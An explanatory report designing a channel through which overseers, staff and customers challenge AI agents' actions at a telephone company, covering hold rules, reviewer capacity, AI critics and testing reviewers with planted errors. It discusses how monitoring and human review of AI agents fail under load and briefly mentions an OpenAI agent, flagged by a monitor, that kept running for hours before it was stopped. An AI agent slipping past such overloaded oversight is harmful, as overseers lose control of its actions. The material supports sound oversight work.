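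In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a fault, they had done more than run the compulsory tests, but often they had only rerun an example or asked the agent to check its work. In one task, the agent ignored refunds when totalling a customer's charges. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. Overseers therefore need to know which mistakes to look for. Asking them how sure they are won't help much, since participants gave high confidence ratings in 79% of the cases where they had missed the fault.

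A better display may not help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

The calculation also leaves out the harm that challenges can do. If overseers file 30 mistaken challenges a week and reviewers wrongly uphold 10% of them, the company will reverse three correct actions each week while correcting 12 errors.

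### Filing a challenge

Any overseer, other employee or affected customer can file a challenge. An overseer presses the "check this" button and writes a sentence about what looks wrong. She doesn't need proof, so that she will use the button readily, just as Toyota's workers pull their cord often when a pull only asks for help. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. The telephone company should set the first standard low and let the reviewer apply the second.

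Customers get a notice of each action that affects them, with its reference number, the reason for it and a link for challenging it. The link matters because few of the people interviewed at the Welsh hospital had heard of its second-opinion service. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the person affected may not be the agent's user. For example, a booking agent might cancel another passenger's trip, and that passenger would have no reference number to quote.

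The case for easy filing is sensible but not proven, and an office worker may still feel that pressing the button accuses someone.

### When a challenge pauses the action

A hold is worthwhile when

p × H > D

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, H is the harm that waiting would prevent, and D is the cost of the delay. Overseers file 15 valid challenges a week (100 × 0.3 × 0.5) and 30 mistaken ones, so a typical challenge has a one-in-three chance of being right. Suppose an overseer challenges a $9,000 supplier payment because the bank account may be wrong, and the company could not recover the money if it was. The expected harm (p × H) is $3,000 and a day's delay (D) would cost $500, so the company should hold the payment. It should hold it even if the chance of error is only 6%, because the expected harm would still be $540.

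For a $60 refund that would cost $25 to delay, the expected harm is $20, so the agent should go ahead. It should also go ahead with a large payment that the bank could easily recall. If recalling it costs $300, then H is $300, not $9,000, and a $500 delay isn't worth it.

The overseer shouldn't have to work this out. The software can apply the rule when she files a challenge, using the share of similar challenges that reviewers have upheld. This follows Toyota's practice of separating a request for help from the decision to stop the line. The company will have no such record for a new kind of action, so for the first few months, holding too many of those actions seems safer than holding too few.

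The company also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the challenge in time. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes blocking the action. In its example, an agent tries to place an order worth €50,000 or more, a manager has ten minutes to answer, and the system refuses the order if no answer comes. That is a good default for payments, but a bad one when waiting is more dangerous than acting. An agent blocking a stolen phone, for example, should act first and let a person check afterwards.

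People can also abuse an automatic hold, for instance by challenging every payment to a supplier they dislike. Reviewers should be able to release an obviously sound payment within minutes, and a customer's challenge should hold only actions on that customer's own account.

### Review, deadlines and replies

The telephone company should use a ruling channel, since ruling channels at US federal agencies have led to identifiable changes far more often than reporting channels. The reviewer must not have approved the action or work for the team that runs the agent, a separation that Martha's Rule also requires. She should open the original records rather than rely on summaries, as Israel's review department did. She also needs the power to cancel or reverse the action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government,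 warns that without such power people can approve actions but cannot meaningfully intervene.

| Severity | Example | Hold? | Reviewers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $9,000 payment that the bank can't recover | Yes | Three | One working day |
| Medium | Closing an account | Yes | One | Two working days |
| Low | $60 refund | No | One | Ten working days |

No institution's record shows that these are the right deadlines. The main constraint is that a hold costs more the longer it lasts. Holding the supplier's payment costs $500 a day, so after six days the hold would cost more than the expected harm of $3,000.

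The reviewer and the filer first agree on a sentence that states the issue, as at the nuclear regulator, and the reply has to address that issue. The reply also includes a list of the records the reviewer checked, her decision and her reasons. Niu recommends a similar step for AI-assisted government, in which someone pairs the system's output with a counter-argument and records how they resolved the disagreement between the two.

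In high-severity cases, the three reviewers each write down a decision before seeing the others'. If one disagrees, her reasons are recorded with the result, because split approvals are much more likely to be wrong than unanimous ones. The company shouldn't order a reviewer to disagree, since a sincere objection is more informative than an assigned one. The choice of three reviewers is a judgement about cost.

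### How much work reviewers can handle

Fifteen valid and 30 mistaken challenges a week, at an average of two hours each, take 90 reviewer hours, not counting any challenges from customers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats reviewer time as a limit on oversight. Review can be thorough only if the number of cases (V) multiplied by the time a proper review takes (L) is no greater than the time reviewers have (C).

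Three reviewers who each have 30 hours a week for this work could just manage 90 hours, with no room for a busy day. Four would have 120 hours. Besanson uses a standard queueing model to show that waits rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. Applied to these four reviewers, it gives the following results:

| Challenges a week | Share of capacity used | Average wait before a review starts |
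|---|---|---|
| 45 | 75% | 1 working hour |
| 55 | 92% | 5 working hours |
| 58 | 97% | 14 working hours |
| 60 or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing |

In the model, challenges arrive at random and reviewers take them in order. Ten extra challenges a week make the average wait five times as long, and many high-severity cases would then miss their one-day deadline. Reviewers can protect those cases by taking them first, but the refunds will wait longer.

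Reviewers could also meet the deadlines by doing worse work. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get less time for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid on average. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which sends a person 500 actions a day to review can be less safe than one which sends five, because the routine cases use up the attention needed for a dangerous one. That argument rests on a model of fatigue, not on tests with people.

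### A flood of AI-written challenges

Suppose the company also lets an AI critic file challenges. The critic checks all 20,000 actions, detects 80 of the 100 errors and wrongly objects to 1% of the 19,900 correct actions. It files 80 + 199 = 279 challenges a week, which need 558 hours of review. Four reviewers can finish 60 a week. After four weeks, 876 challenges are waiting, nearly 15 weeks' work, and the reviewers can no longer meet the deadlines.

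AI developers could face this problem on a larger scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them. At that rate, people would need almost two years to review 5,000 flags from a single incident, though the company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

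The telephone company could screen the critic's challenges first. Suppose someone spends ten minutes on each and passes 80% of the valid ones and 20% of the mistaken ones:

| | No screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges that get a full review | 279 | 104 |
| Hours of work a week, including screening | 558 | 254 |
| Reviewers needed | 19 | 9 |
| Errors corrected | 64 | 51 |

Screening saves about 300 hours a week but leaves 13 more errors uncorrected. The screened critic still corrects over four times as many errors as the overseers do, with less than three times the work, so banning AI-written challenges would be a mistake. These results depend on the critic's false-alarm rate. If it were 10% instead of 1%, the critic would file 2,070 challenges a week, and the ten-minute checks alone would take 345 hours.

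Screening can miss a serious problem here, as at the nuclear regulator. The 175 rejected challenges include 16 valid ones. The company should therefore pick ten of them at random each week for a full review. It would find about one valid challenge a week, enough to show over a few months whether the screening was getting worse. Reviewers should also combine challenges about the same fault, so that 200 complaints about changed account numbers become one case.

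If reviewers still can't keep up, Reid and colleagues would have the company slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. Blycha and colleagues propose a legal architecture in which a flood of cases referred to a person would automatically narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. Both proposals put the burden on the company that chose to run so many agents, which seems fair. But if every challenge counted towards the limit, anyone with a chatbot could shut down an agent by sending enough of them, so only challenges that pass screening should count.

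*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes rationing submissions in a publishing system for AI researchers. Whoever operates an agent would earn credits by reviewing others' work and spend them to submit more. The telephone company could adapt this by giving each AI critic a weekly allowance of challenges that shrinks when its challenges fail. It shouldn't ration customers' challenges this way, because customers shouldn't have to earn the right to dispute a phone bill.

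### Protecting people who file

Two-thirds of the challenges in this example are mistaken, so the company can't hold a failed challenge against the person who filed it. It should keep filers' names from their managers and let a colleague file for someone who is afraid to, as the nuclear regulator does. An outside arbitrator should decide claims of retaliation, since internal investigators have loyalties and careers of their own.

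These choices rest on weak evidence. The failures of weaker protections are well documented, but no agency's record shows that this combination works.

Blycha and colleagues would record who gave each approval, so that anyone who approves by reflex has to answer for it. This could balance the risk of speaking up, because staying silent would also be risky. But if the company punishes only bad approvals, overseers will protect themselves by challenging everything, and the reviewers will again have a 15-week queue.

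### Changing or suspending an agent

The telephone company needs a rule that requires a decision about the agent when challenges repeatedly succeed, so that it doesn't repeat Robodebt, where successful appeals left the method unchanged. If reviewers uphold three challenges with the same cause in a month, the team that runs the agent has five working days to correct the fault or send all such cases to a person. The team also has to search the agent's past actions for the same mistake.

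This could matter more than all the individual corrections. Suppose 40 of the 100 weekly errors come from changed account numbers. The channel corrects about five of those a week. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes 22 failures in one working AI system. People discovered about 70% of them by looking at the output. Audits had prevented none of the failures in advance, but they blocked 87% of repeats. If the telephone company did as well, it would prevent about 35 errors a week, nearly three times as many as the channel corrects one by one. One system is a small basis for such a forecast, but the mechanism is simple. People are needed to discover a new kind of mistake, and software can then look for it every day.

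The three-challenge rule would miss rare faults. If a fault causes two errors a week, the channel will correct about one a month, so the count won't reach three in time. For high-severity actions, one upheld challenge should start an investigation. An employee who objects to using an agent at all should also be able to start an investigation by submitting several cases.

The company can use the hold rule again to decide whether to suspend an agent. If the 40 account-number errors cause $200 of harm each, they cost $8,000 a week. If clerks could handle those accounts for $5,000 a week, the agent should stop handling them until someone corrects the fault.

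A manager whose bonus doesn't depend on the agent's savings should make this decision. Niu suggests checking such independence by looking for recorded cases where the safety team delayed or blocked something. The company should also publish a list of changes to its agents, in line with Abiri's call for stable change logs, and say which changes began with a challenge.

### Trials of similar channels

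No published trial appears to have tested a complete channel of this kind. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In August 2024, 302 customer service workers supervised an AI agent that handled some of the simpler chats, while another 345 handled all their chats themselves. When software detected trouble in a chat, it passed the chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over at any time.

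The agent made chats shorter and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers rated the chats it was eligible to handle much lower. Workers maintained service quality when the software transferred a technical problem the agent couldn't solve. They did less well when it transferred a customer who was already frustrated, and they made less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer got angry, were better able to limit the damage.

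Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the two groups, but it didn't randomly assign the kind of takeover, so some of these differences may come from harder cases. The agent was a 2024 system, and current ones probably need human intervention less often. Still, the result is a reason to let overseers challenge an action as soon as they have doubts, without waiting for a software alarm.

The other evidence is mostly from simulations. Besanson ran 50 simulations of a purchasing task, and the proposed system never broke its strict rules. But Besanson assumed that the software could recognise breaches perfectly, and didn't test whether a human reviewer would make the right decision. Blycha and colleagues also plan to run simulations, and they accept that their design can't ensure that a person thinks carefully about a case.

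### Testing whether the channel is for show

The best way to test human reviewers is to plant errors in the work they check. US airport security projects fake images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues give both examples, and they found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work at the leading developers. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

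The telephone company could also test its reviewers by sending them some challenges with known answers. If it planted 100 errors a month among the agents' actions, overseers would challenge about 15 of them on the figures above. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, so a change of a few points between months means little. Reid and colleagues suggest having people judge some past cases with plenty of time, then checking how many of the same errors overseers catch at their normal workload.

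Planted errors will probably make overseers look better than they are, because people are more careful when they suspect a test. That extra care may not last long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only weak evidence.

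The company should also report reversals separately for each level of severity. Suppose reviewers reverse 20 of 40 challenged refunds and none of five challenged payments. The overall reversal rate of 44% looks respectable, but reviewers reversed decisions only when doing so cost the company almost nothing.

Reply times can mislead in a similar way. Pistillo and colleagues would add up the times from action to alarm, alarm to review, and review to remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent. A report that covered only the first two stages would have shown a response time of 18 minutes at most.

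*AgentArcEval* (2025), a method for assessing the design of AI agents, proposes measuring how long challenges take to resolve and what share of them lead to a meaningful correction. A company could score well on both by handing out small refunds quickly and never repairing the agent. It should also list each change it made because of a challenge, and check whether the kind of error challenged became rarer and whether the careers of people who filed challenges have suffered.

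A channel can get worse while most of its figures improve. If overseers became afraid to file and challenged only 10% of the errors they noticed, down from 50%, valid challenges would fall from 15 a week to three, and corrections from 12 to about two. Reviewers would answer faster and miss no deadlines, and there would be fewer filers to retaliate against. The decline would show up in the results for planted errors, because overseers would now challenge only three in 100.
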